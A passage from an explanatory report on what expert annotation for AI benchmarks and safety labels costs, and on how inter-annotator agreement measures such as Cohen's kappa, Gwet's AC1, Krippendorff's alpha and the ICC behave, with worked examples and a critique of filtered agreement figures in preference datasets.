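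Each project took about an hour and a half to build and an hour to check. In one case, annotators turned a program that forecast energy consumption into one that predicted lap times in motor racing, then rebuilt it with other libraries. Ninety minutes seems fast for projects that average 744 lines of code, but the annotators had tools that generate code, which may explain some of the speed.

Li and colleagues put the total at approximately 1,400 person-hours. Multiplying their times per task by the number of finished tasks gives 1,433 hours, so the total seems to include little or no time for other work. But the annotators also abandoned tasks that had no equivalent in the second library, still failed their tests after five rounds of repair (ten for projects), or remained inconsistent after a senior expert stepped in. All the annotators had also passed an entrance quiz, attended a workshop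 and completed trial tasks before they began. If a fifth of the work went on abandoned tasks, each finished small task took 44 minutes rather than 35.

The annotators earned $24 an hour, which comes to $14 for a small task, $60 for a project and around $34,000 for the whole set, not counting abandoned work. Checking took 43 per cent of the reported time on small tasks and 40 per cent on projects, about the same proportion as in the drug-question example.

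### Items that experts correct

Experts spend less time on each item if a language model writes the first draft. In *KoBLEX*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft 3,035 questions about Korean law. Each draft has a short story, a question, an answer and the statutory provisions that support the answer. In one, a man forges an official certificate and a woman buys it to get a job, and the question is what penalty each of them faces.

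The model then checked whether each of its draft questions really needed all the provisions listed, and whether the story, question and answer were consistent with them. Of the drafts, 816 (27 per cent) passed. The pass rate on the first check fell from 95 per cent for questions that rested on one provision to 1 per cent for those that were supposed to need four. If a human author charged $100 a draft and had a 1 per cent pass rate, each usable question would cost $10,000. Failed drafts cost little when a model writes them, but even so, none of the 226 questions in the finished set needs four provisions.

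Law school graduates and students did the human part of the work. Each question had one reviser and three raters, who scored it for fluency, practicality, relevance, legal accuracy and complexity. Lee and colleagues paid 100,000 won, or about $75, for a batch of 20 revisions and 60 ratings, which covers 20 questions. The experts' pay therefore came to about $3.75 for each question they were given.

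The expert cost of each retained question depends on how many questions the experts reviewed and rejected. If they had reviewed all 816, each of the 226 retained questions would have cost $13.54 in expert pay. Lee and colleagues set some questions aside before expert review to balance the difficulty levels, so the actual cost should be between $3.75 and $13.54.

The time is less certain than the money. Lee and colleagues estimated that a batch took about 2.5 hours, or less than two minutes for each revision or rating. In that time, an expert had to read the story and the statutes and then either correct the item or score it on all five criteria. If a batch took five hours, the team would have paid the same amount, but the experts would have earned $15 an hour instead of $30.

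*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how the hours were spent. The study used 432 Chinese civil judgments to test whether a model detects when a client has left something out. From each judgment, a language model wrote two conversations between a client and a lawyer, one with all the facts that mattered and one missing a fact on which the outcome depended.

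Two experts with master's degrees in law divided the judgments between them and spent 12 hours each on checks and corrections, or 3 minutes and 20 seconds per judgment. They had to do four things in that time:

- make sure that the model had picked out the facts relevant to the dispute;
- add anything missing from the complete conversation;
- remove any trace of the decisive fact from the incomplete one;
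- delete personal information that the automatic filter had missed.

The court's statement of the facts could run to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the experts can't have spent long on many of the cases. Only one expert checked each judgment, so this arrangement can't show how often a second expert would have made different corrections.

Writing by hand was much slower. The same two experts spent 14 hours writing 72 example conversations for the model, or nearly 12 minutes each. At that pace, all 864 conversations in the test would have taken 168 hours. With the model, the examples and checks took 38 hours in total, which saves more than three-quarters of the time if a check of about three minutes is good enough.

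The experts worked 98 hours in all. Besides the 38 hours just described, they spent 30 reviewing conversations that students had written for a preliminary study, 10 testing an AI judge and 20 testing a program that played the client. At $15 an hour, the checks alone cost 83 cents per judgment. All the expert work cost $3.40 per judgment, and the $560 paid to the students raises that to $4.70. A team adding one more judgment could budget 83 cents, but a team creating a similar test from scratch would need closer to $4.70 per judgment.

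### Items that already exist

Other teams avoid the cost of writing questions by starting with existing material. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected examination questions from Chinese universities for *LLMEval-Fair*. Graduate students trained in the relevant subjects removed questions with factual errors or irrelevant answers, with two students independently reviewing each question.

The 38 people who annotated and cleaned the questions received $48,700 in total, or 62 cents for each of the 78,009 questions kept. The total covers all their paid work, including any on questions they rejected, so this figure is closer to a full cost than most of the others here. It is low partly because the universities bore the cost of writing the questions. The reviews must also have been quick. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, 62 cents pays for two reviews of about 75 seconds each.

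A language model then turned the 78,009 questions into 228,604, for instance by turning a four-option multiple-choice question into four fill-in-the-blank questions. The cost of the human work falls to 21 cents per question if each counts as a separate item. But four questions made from one are likely to test much the same knowledge, and they may well repeat any error that both reviewers missed in the original.

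*MRMR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also took its questions from an existing test. The new work was finding documents that would help answer them, such as a web page about the disease shown on a microscope slide. An AI search tool suggested pages, and human annotators judged whether each supported the correct answer. For 38.2 per cent of the questions, the tool found nothing relevant, so the annotators searched the web and put together a document themselves.

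On average, a question took 10 minutes to annotate and 4 to validate. Those times include a good deal of rejected work. Depending on the subject, the team discarded 30 to 60 per cent of the candidate documents because the human and the AI model that had screened them disagreed or the case was unclear. The questions were kept, so the share of questions kept would reflect none of this loss.

The annotators for *MRMR* earned a base rate of $7 an hour and spent about 14 minutes on each question, so a question cost about $1.63. The researchers call them experts, but of the 21 who were not also authors, seven were undergraduates, ten were studying for a master's degree and four for a doctorate. A third-year student of clinical medicine handled questions on diagnosis. That level of training may be enough to recognise a helpful web page, but an experienced pathologist would presumably charge more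 for the same work.

### The same hours at one wage

The table compares these projects with two collections of rubrics, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* and *ProfBench*. The last column shows what the expert time would cost at $100 an hour, so that differences reflect the amount of work rather than local pay. Many entries are calculated from the reported figures, and most leave out rejected work.

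| Item | Expert time per item | Hourly pay | Expert pay per item | Total expert time or pay | Cost per item at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coding task, Li and colleagues | 20 min to build, 15 to check | $24 | $14 | About 930 hours | $58 |
| Coding project, Li and colleagues | 90 min to build, 60 to check | $24 | $60 | About 500 hours | $250 |
| Legal question, Lee and colleagues | 7.5 min for one revision and three ratings (estimate) | About $30 | $3.75 before rejections | $850 to $3,060 | $12.50 |
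| Legal judgment with two conversations, *LexPilot* | 3.3 min to check, 13.6 with all expert work | $15 | $0.83, or $3.40 with all expert work | 98 hours, $1,470 | $5.60, or $23 |
| Question with supporting documents, *MRMR* | 10 min to annotate, 4 to validate | $7 | $1.63 | About 130 hours for 555 questions | $23 |
| Examination question, *LLMEval-Fair* | Two reviews | – | $0.62 | $48,700 | – |
| Rubric for a clinical note, *Case-Specific Rubrics* | 17.7 min | – | – | 919 hours | $30 |
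| Professional task with rubric, *ProfBench* | 10 to 20 hours | – | – | – | $1,000 to $2,000 |

Even if every expert earns the same wage, the cost of an item ranges from a few dollars to $2,000, mainly because some items require the expert to invent much more than others. In the rows that cost less than $25, nobody had to think of a case or a question from scratch. The professionals in *ProfBench* had to invent everything, including 15 to 60 criteria per task. That works out to between 10 and 80 minutes per criterion, which is less extreme than the figure for the whole task.

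The reported times are rounded and come from the people who ran the projects, who have reasons to err in either direction. A high total makes a dataset look carefully made, while a low estimate of the hours behind a fixed fee makes the pay look generous. The number of steps may be more useful for planning than the minutes. Both the coding tasks and the Korean legal questions needed more than one person per item, so a budget that covers only the first person will be too small.

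### What a safety label might cost

Safety labels usually require little writing, but several specialists may rate each item. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists each rated all 360 replies. If they took three minutes to read and mark each reply, each psychiatrist would have spent 18 hours on the ratings. With 90 minutes of training each, the three would have spent 58.5 hours in total. That is almost ten minutes of specialist time per reply, or about $16 at $100 an hour. With only 100 replies, the same training would be spread over fewer items, and the cost per reply would rise to $19.50.

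It is harder to decide what share of labels to keep here than for coding tasks, because there are no tests to run. A developer might keep only the replies on which the three psychiatrists roughly agree. If half were kept, each would cost around $32. But the discarded half would probably include many of the ambiguous messages, like the one about the long sleeves, which are the ones the developer most needed psychiatrists to judge. It might make more sense to keep all three ratings and count every reply as usable.

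Scenarios cost more to produce, but developers can spread the cost over more items. If each of the 106 scenarios that clinicians wrote for Mock and colleagues took an hour to write and 20 minutes to check, the set would cost about $14,100 at $100 an hour, excluding work on the safety criteria. That is $133 per scenario, $14 for each of the 983 variants, or 43 cents per simulated conversation. Reuse also spreads mistakes, so an unrealistic detail in one scenario would appear in about nine variants and some 300 conversations.

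### Pay and overhead

Hourly rates in these projects run from $7 to about $33, and they vary more with where and how annotators were recruited than with the difficulty of the work. *MRMR* paid $7 to compete with teaching assistant wages at the annotators' universities. Lee and colleagues paid law students and graduates in Korea roughly four times the Korean minimum wage, which was twice what the two experts with master's degrees earned on *LexPilot*. Hartmann paid £15 an hour on Prolific, which is very high for that platform, but the local students got more, a flat 30 Swiss francs (about $33) for roughly an hour.

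Many of these people were students or recent graduates, and practising surgeons or law firm partners would probably charge much more. The times in the table are therefore a safer guide than the prices, though seniority might change the times too. A specialist may spot an error faster than a student, or may take longer because she sees problems the student would miss.

The client may pay more than the worker's wage. The $40.98 per 100 labels in Hartmann's study corresponds to £15 for 48 labels at about $1.31 to the pound, so it appears to cover wages alone. Any fee charged by Prolific would be extra. *LexPilot* recruited its experts through Panshi Data, a commercial annotation service, and gives a single rate of $15 an hour. It is unclear how much of that the experts received. Such a fee applies to rejected drafts as well as accepted ones. In the drug-question example, a 30 per cent fee on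 all the labour would raise the cost of a usable question from $278 to $361.

Paying by the batch, as was done for the Korean legal questions, makes the client's bill predictable but rewards experts for working fast. Paying by the hour removes that incentive, but the client pays more if the work is slow. Some teams tried to protect quality in other ways. *MRMR* adjusted pay by about 10 per cent based on quality and advised annotators to do no more than ten questions a day. *LLMEval-Fair* spread each person's work over 30 to 60 days to avoid mistakes from fatigue. These precautions are sensible, but they make a project last longer and may add to management costs.

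Saving time on checks can make a project look more efficient than it is. Suppose the two doctors who check the drug questions each spend 10 minutes on each draft instead of 20. A hundred drafts now cost $13,333. The hurried doctors miss some faults and accept 75 drafts, where careful checkers would have accepted 60. The cost per accepted question drops from $278 to $178, but 15 of the accepted questions are faulty, so the cost per sound question is $222. The developer has still saved money on each sound question, but one in five questions in the set is wrong, and the developer does not know which ones.

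## How is disagreement between annotators measured?

The developer of the drug questions can count how often the two doctors gave different verdicts without knowing which accepted questions are faulty. Because counting disagreements doesn't require the right answers, they are the easiest evidence to collect about the quality of labels. Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different people give the same item the same label. Researchers calculate it in several ways, which can produce very different numbers from the same labels.

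The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that received the same label from both people. Suppose two psychiatrists each label 1,000 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe:

| | Second psychiatrist: unsafe | Second psychiatrist: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist: unsafe | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| First psychiatrist: safe | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

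The two psychiatrists agree on 940 of the 1,000 replies, or 94 per cent, but 920 of those are replies that both considered safe. When one psychiatrist calls a reply unsafe, the other does so only 20 times in 50, or 40 per cent of the time. This low agreement is a concern for a developer who wants a filter for unsafe replies.

Two annotators who each labelled 50 of the 1,000 replies unsafe at random would still agree on 90.5 per cent of the set, on average. Each would label 95 per cent of replies safe, so both would say "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent, and both would say "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent.

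Chance-corrected agreement is what remains after subtracting the agreement expected if raters labelled at random with their usual frequencies. Jacob Cohen proposed the best-known version, kappa, in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For the 1,000 replies, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. It would be 1 if the psychiatrists agreed on everything and 0 if they agreed no more often than expected by chance. If each psychiatrist had called half the replies unsafe and they had still agreed on 94 per cent, expected agreement would have been 50 per cent and kappa would have been 0.88.

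The psychiatrists could be equally skilled in both cases. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, considered raters who are equally accurate on both kinds of item and make their mistakes independently. Their percentage agreement stays the same however common each kind is, but kappa falls as either kind becomes rare. The table above is the expected result if each psychiatrist is right about 96.9 per cent of the time and about 20 of the 1,000 replies really are unsafe. With 500 unsafe replies, the same psychiatrists would get a kappa of 0.88. A developer could therefore more than double kappa by adding unsafe replies to the sample, even if the psychiatrists' judgement did not improve.

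The low figure is still useful to the developer because it reflects how many of the unsafe labels are wrong. At 96.9 per cent accuracy, each psychiatrist wrongly labels about 30 of the 980 safe replies as unsafe. These errors are a small share of the safe replies but about 60 per cent of the 50 unsafe labels.

### What counts as chance?

When one label dominates, kappa can be zero even if annotators agree on almost every item. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters gave the same score to 13 of 14 AI models on one attribute, yet kappa was 0.00. Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every item the same label and the other does not, because observed agreement then equals the agreement expected by chance. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports zeros for the same reason, in subsets where one annotator chose only the dominant class.

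The geospatial study also reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed about all 14 models. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 unless every item received the same label. In that case the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, as *ragR* (2026) points out. The zero presumably came from a software convention rather than the formula.

Gwet blamed such results on the way Cohen calculated chance agreement. Cohen's calculation assumes that any label might be a guess, and that a rater guesses each label as often as they usually assign it. Gwet assumed instead that a rater either knows the answer or tosses a fair coin. If at least one of two raters tosses a coin, they agree half the time.

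Nobody can observe how often raters toss a coin to choose a label, so Gwet estimated it from the label frequencies as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that raters call unsafe. His measure, AC1, takes half of this, 2p(1 − p), as the expected chance agreement. For the 1,000 replies, p is 0.05, so raters are estimated to toss a coin on 19 per cent of replies and agree by chance on 9.5 per cent. AC1 is therefore (0.94 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095), or 0.93.

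The estimate is weakest when labels are evenly split. If p is 0.5, the formula implies that raters label every reply by coin toss, but then they would agree only 50 per cent of the time, not 94 per cent. An even split may mean that half the replies are unsafe.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2p(1 − p) is also how often two independent raters would disagree if both used the label with frequency p. They think it makes little sense to compare observed agreement with expected disagreement. AC1 can also be high when the labels are unrelated. The two people with their eyes shut would get an AC1 of 0.90. Even if they never labelled the same item unsafe, AC1 would be 0.89, so with these label frequencies it can only vary between 0.89 and 1. Gwet's simulations found AC1 closer than kappa to the "true" agreement, but he had defined true agreement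 using his own coin-tossing model.

A simpler correction fixes expected agreement for two labels at 50 per cent, whatever their frequencies. The table compares the three.

| Measure | Expected agreement, 5% unsafe | Psychiatrists, 5% unsafe | Same 94% agreement, 50% unsafe | Random picks, 5% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | – | 94% | 94% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0 |
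| Fixed at 50 per cent | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.095 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

A kappa of 0.37 and a Gwet coefficient of 0.93 can both be reasonable descriptions of agreement among the same psychiatrists. In Gwet's model, raters who are right 96.9 per cent of the time guess at random on only about 62 replies in 1,000, but those guesses produce most of their unsafe labels. I would normally give kappa more weight for safety labels, because developers collect them mainly to find the unsafe replies.

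The safest course is to publish more than one measure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which treats AI judges as annotators, reports percentage agreement and two chance-corrected measures because safety labels are often very unevenly distributed. A paper can also report agreement separately for each label, here 40 per cent for "unsafe" and 97 per cent for "safe".

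When a list of categories is long, annotators can appear to agree more because they leave many of the same categories blank. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives an example in which three people marked four news sentences for 31 types of bias, choosing as many as applied. If two blanks count as agreement, they agreed on 91.4 per cent of decisions and AC1 was 0.90. Removing the 20 types that nobody had used reduced agreement to 75.8 per cent and AC1 to 0.65, while a kappa-type measure stayed at 0.23. Four sentences are too few to show much about media bias, but the arithmetic would be the same for a list of harms. Unused types should count towards agreement only if the annotators actually considered them.

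Preference judgements are largely free of the problem of rare labels. If the developer shuffles the order of the two replies, raters should choose the first about half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is about 50 per cent. Agreement on 70 per cent of pairs then gives a kappa of about 0.40.

### More raters, missing ratings and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa works for two raters. Fleiss' kappa allows any number, provided every item has the same number of ratings. For each item, it uses the share of pairs of raters who agree:

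agreement on an item = sum over labels of m(m − 1) ÷ [r(r − 1)]

Here r is the number of raters and m is the number who chose a particular label. If two of three psychiatrists call a reply unsafe, agreement on it is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (3 × 2), or one-third, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees. Observed agreement is the average of this value over all items. Expected agreement is the sum of the squared label frequencies, pooled across raters. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

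Suppose three psychiatrists label 100 replies. All three call 4 unsafe, two call another 6 unsafe, one calls another 10 unsafe, and none calls the remaining 80 unsafe. Average agreement between pairs of psychiatrists is 89.3 per cent. They used "unsafe" for 34 of their 300 labels, or 11.3 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.113² + 0.887², or 79.9 per cent. Fleiss' kappa is 0.47.

Krippendorff's alpha copes with missing ratings and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others:

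alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and expected disagreement is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. For plain categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. In the 1,000-reply example, observed disagreement is 0.06 and expected disagreement is just over 0.095, so alpha is about 0.37.

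Alpha differs slightly from Cohen's kappa, although *Counting on Consensus* equates them for two raters and unordered categories. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's separate category frequencies, while alpha pools them. Menzner and Leidner show that when no ratings are missing, alpha for a yes-or-no label differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction that shrinks as the number of ratings grows.

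If one of the three psychiatrists skips a reply, alpha can still use the other two ratings as a pair. Filling the gap with "safe" would be a mistake, because it would record a judgement nobody made.

On a scale from 1 to 5, distance is commonly measured as the squared difference, so the distance between ratings of 4 and 5 is 1, while the distance between ratings of 1 and 5 is 16. When there are two raters, weighted kappa gives similar partial credit for near misses. In the geospatial study, raters disagreed most often about how accessible the models were, but always by one level, and weighted kappa was 0.912. Ordinary kappa was lower because it gives no partial credit.

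Choosing the distance between labels requires a judgement about the task. If a developer blocks only unsafe replies, disagreement between "borderline" and "unsafe" affects users, while disagreement between "safe" and "borderline" does not, even though the two steps look equal on the scale.

### Numerical ratings

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in numerical ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from the raters. Suppose one psychiatrist rates three replies 1, 2 and 3 for empathy, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the replies in the same order, but the second rates each reply two points higher.

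Researchers can calculate an ICC for consistency, which ignores such a constant gap, or for absolute agreement, which counts it. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, give both formulas. With k raters and n items:

consistency = (R − E) ÷ [R + (k − 1)E]

absolute agreement = (R − E) ÷ [R + (k − 1)E + k(C − E)/n]

R is k times the variance of the items' average scores, and C is n times the variance of the raters' average scores. E is the variation left after accounting for both. In the example, R is 2, C is 6 and E is 0, so consistency is 2 ÷ 2, or 1, and absolute agreement is 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or 0.33.

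If the developer only wants to know which reply is best, it can use either psychiatrist's scores. But if it releases every reply that scores at least 3, it needs a measure of absolute agreement, because the first psychiatrist would pass one reply and the second would pass all three. Ordinary correlation wouldn't reveal this problem either, because it ignores constant gaps between raters' scores.

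These formulas give the reliability of one rater's scores. For the average of k raters it is higher:

reliability of the average = k × ICC ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the pooled figure was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of all three. The higher figure is correct if the developer trains on the average, but it would be misleading if only one psychiatrist rates each future reply.

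Intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) carry labels such as ICC(2,1). The first number gives the study design, which is 1 if different people rate each item, 2 if the same people rate every item and represent a larger pool of raters, and 3 if the same people rate every item and are the only raters of interest. The second part shows whether the coefficient applies to one rater's scores or to the average of several raters' scores. A developer who plans to recruit more psychiatrists usually needs design 2.

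The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. If real differences between replies have a variance of 1 and the raters' errors have a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. If the replies were more uniform, with a variance of 0.25, the same raters would get an ICC of 0.33. Rare labels have a similar effect on kappa.

Measured agreement also depends on what counts as an item. Badawi and colleagues compared AI judges with human experts on replies to 1,000 conversations, but averaged each model's scores over all the conversations before calculating the ICCs. The ICCs therefore measure how well judges and experts agree about each model's average quality. Agreement about a single reply could be much lower, because averaging removes most of the variation between conversations.

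### When agreement is worse than chance

Alpha is negative when two ratings of the same item differ more, on average, than two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. This can happen even if annotators don't rank items in opposite orders. If one psychiatrist gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, their ratings differ on every reply. Two ratings drawn at random from the whole set would differ only about half the time, so alpha is close to −1.

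A steady difference in strictness probably explains much of the alpha of −0.203 that Jafari and colleagues found for boundaries, where one psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of replies a 2. They describe some raters scoring low where another scored high, but a steady difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. Raters might close such a gap by agreeing on what the scale means, but being more careful would not help.

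The lowest possible Fleiss' kappa also depends on the number of raters. With three raters and two labels, at least one pair must agree on every item, so agreement cannot fall below one-third, as a formula in Menzner and Leidner confirms. If the labels are evenly split, the lowest possible kappa is then −0.33. A reader who expects the scale to reach −1 would mistake this value for mild disagreement, when it is the most that three raters can disagree.

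### What counts as acceptable?

Researchers often translate these measures into words. The table gives the scales they cite most, for three different measures.

| Proposed by | Measure | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Up to 0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Altman | Kappa | The same bands: poor, fair, moderate, good, very good |
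| Krippendorff | Alpha | Below 0.67 unreliable, 0.67–0.79 acceptable, 0.80 or more good |
| Cicchetti | ICC | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 or more excellent |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.50 poor, 0.50–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.90 good, 0.90 or more excellent |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands in their 1977 scale were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prefers Altman's version, partly because Landis and Koch's label "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true. An ICC of 0.80 is excellent on Cicchetti's scale but only good on Koo and Li's, and an ICC of 0.45 is fair on Cicchetti's but poor on Koo and Li's.

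Applying a scale to the wrong measure is worse. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On Landis and Koch's scale, their agreement would be "moderate" by kappa but "substantial" by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue against using these labels for AC1. For the 1,000 replies, switching from kappa to AC1 would change the label for the psychiatrists' agreement from "fair" to "almost perfect".

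Even for kappa alone, no cut-off suits every set of items. The same psychiatrists' kappa would be above or below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.67 depending on how many unsafe replies were in the sample. *Counting on Consensus* cites critics who find fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and prefer to compare the result with those from repetitions of the same study. That seems a better test of whether a labelling process is stable, although it costs more than applying a fixed threshold.

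The acceptable level of agreement should also depend on how the labels will be used. A kappa of 0.5 might be good enough for choosing which conversations a specialist reads first, but it would be a weak basis for automatically blocking replies unless the developer had other evidence that the labels were right.

### How precise is the figure?

A 95 per cent confidence interval shows roughly how much a measure could vary by chance, depending on which items were chosen. A standard formula that Gwet sets out gives an interval of about 0.24 to 0.49 for the psychiatrists' kappa of 0.37. This is wide for 1,000 replies because kappa depends heavily on the few that someone called unsafe. With 100 replies in the same proportions, the psychiatrists would agree on only two unsafe replies, and the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.77.

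With small samples, the confidence interval may be wrong. Gwet simulated raters who seldom guessed, on sets in which 95 per cent of items were of one kind. With 20 items, the true variance of kappa was nearly five times the formula's estimate, so an interval based on the formula would have been less than half as wide as it should be. With 100 items, the estimated variance almost matched the true one.

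The usual confidence intervals also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of raters. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that earlier methods accounted only for the sampling of items. If three psychiatrists rate 10,000 replies, the interval may be very narrow, but it applies only to those three. Another three could disagree with one another much more or much less, and rating more replies would not reduce that uncertainty.

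Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that a widely used variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, adopted by SPSS and other packages, is invalid for confidence intervals because Fleiss derived it on the assumption that raters agree only by chance. The formula can help test that assumption, but rejecting it shows only that the agreement isn't due to chance alone, which is a very low standard for people whose labels will train a safety filter.

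Small samples are a problem for the ICC too. Badawi and colleagues had only nine models to compare after they excluded each judge's scores for its own model family. Their 95 per cent intervals were between 0.142 and 0.790 wide, and the widest covered most of the scale.

### Asking the same rater twice

A developer can give psychiatrists some replies a second time, after a delay and mixed in with new ones, and compare each person's first and second labels. The formulas for agreement between two raters also work here, with the two occasions in place of the two raters. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee prostheses, did this with three readers and measured the agreement between their first and repeat readings with both kappa and AC1.

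Comparing the agreement between annotators with each annotator's own consistency helps to separate carelessness from different standards. Suppose the two psychiatrists agree on 94 per cent of replies. If each also repeats only 94 per cent of her own labels when she labels the same replies again, occasional slips could account for all their disagreement. If each repeats 99 per cent, most of the disagreement must have another cause, such as different ideas of what "unsafe" means.

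Repeat labels can overstate an annotator's consistency, because a psychiatrist, for example, may remember what she wrote the first time. Consistency also doesn't make labels useful, since an annotator who calls everything safe is perfectly consistent.

Rare labels are a problem here too. The scan study's sample-size calculation gave 59 as the number of cases needed to show that kappa was above 0.50. Each psychiatrist would have called only about three replies unsafe in a random sample of 59 from the 1,000. The developer could deliberately repeat more of the unsafe replies, but kappa for that sample would not be comparable with kappa for the full set.

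### Can people agree and be wrong?

If two raters make mistakes independently and each labels a share a of items correctly, they agree on a² + (1 − a)² of them. If they agree on 94 per cent of items, each rater's accuracy could be either 96.9 or 3.1 per cent, so agreement alone is not enough to tell whether both are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

Psychiatrists could plausibly share blind spots, even though the second case is far-fetched for them. If 40 of the 920 replies that both psychiatrists called safe encouraged self-harm in slang neither knew, every measure of agreement would stay the same.

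Some ways of raising agreement make labels worse. *Counting on Consensus* warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which may increase agreement for the wrong reasons. Oversimplified instructions can do the same. Low agreement does not prove that the work was poor, since a reply may be ambiguous or the psychiatrists may have sound reasons for using different standards.

### What a paper needs to report

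A sentence such as "agreement was substantial (0.72)" is almost impossible to interpret. Drawing on the recommendations of *Counting on Consensus* and of Menzner and Leidner, a paper should give at least the following:

- the number of items and raters, how many people rated each item, and how the researchers handled missing ratings;
- how they chose the items, and how often raters used each label;
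- the exact measure, including the distance used for alpha or the form of ICC, and whether they chose it before seeing the results;
- percentage agreement, with separate figures for each label or harm category;
- a confidence interval, and whether it allows for the choice of raters as well as items;
- the raters' training, and whether they labelled independently.

Researchers should calculate agreement before annotators discuss their differences. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, two annotators worked separately and then settled their discrepancies by consensus. The published agreement figures are from before that discussion. Figures from afterwards would mainly have shown that the two could compromise.

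For two raters and two labels, the four raw counts are the most useful result to publish, and also the shortest. From the counts 20, 30, 30 and 920, a reader can calculate percentage agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1, and can see that the psychiatrists agreed on only 20 unsafe replies.

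## How far do experts agree on preferences and safety?

In the first years of training on human feedback, developers seldom published agreement figures. Jafari and colleagues cite a 2023 review which found that most major papers gave none in their methods sections. In 2022, however, OpenAI reported that its labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Anthropic reported the same year that its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who supplied its helpfulness and harmlessness data on about 63 per cent. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.46 and 0.26.

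Few of those annotators were specialists, so developers could reasonably hope that people with degrees and professional experience would agree more often.

### Preference data before and after filtering

Agreement figures are much higher in newer collections. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Each annotator scored a pair of replies from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so annotators had to prefer one reply unless they considered neither valid.

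| Part of HelpSteer3 | Entry requirement | Comparisons | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Standard | 18,638 | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 0.894 |
| Code | Work in software engineering | 8,857 | 0.897 |
| Languages other than English | Fluency | 8,063 | 0.857 |

Annotators with science degrees or programming jobs agreed with one another about as well as the general group did. This doesn't show that expertise makes no difference, because Wang and colleagues filtered the scores before calculating kappa. Three to five people scored each comparison, and the team kept the three scores closest to one another. If those three were more than two points apart, the team dropped the comparison.

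A year earlier, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used almost the same procedure in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and published kappa at each stage. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw scores, 0.843 after the filter, and 0.878 when they also removed comparisons whose average score rounded to zero.

The filter would produce a high kappa even if the annotators never read the replies. If five people each picked one of the six scores at random, at least three would pick scores on the same side of zero, and scores on the same side are never more than two points apart. The filter would therefore drop no comparisons, and the three scores it kept for each one would have a weighted kappa above 0.8. With only three people guessing, the filter would drop 72 per cent of the comparisons, but kappa for the rest would still be about 0.83.

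The raw kappa of 0.489 for HelpSteer2 shows that its annotators agreed more often than they would have by guessing. Only the raw figure shows this. The 0.890 for HelpSteer3 as a whole covers only the labels kept after filtering, so it is very little guide to how often two programmers or two scientists would prefer the same reply.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed individual annotators' labels, including those left out of the published version of HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where they inferred each annotator's preference from separate helpfulness scores, and 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 24 per cent of comparisons in HelpSteer2 and 39 per cent in MultiPref, not counting comparisons where everyone saw a tie or only a slight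 difference. Sharper splits, in which each reply had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, made up 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 and 11 per cent of MultiPref.

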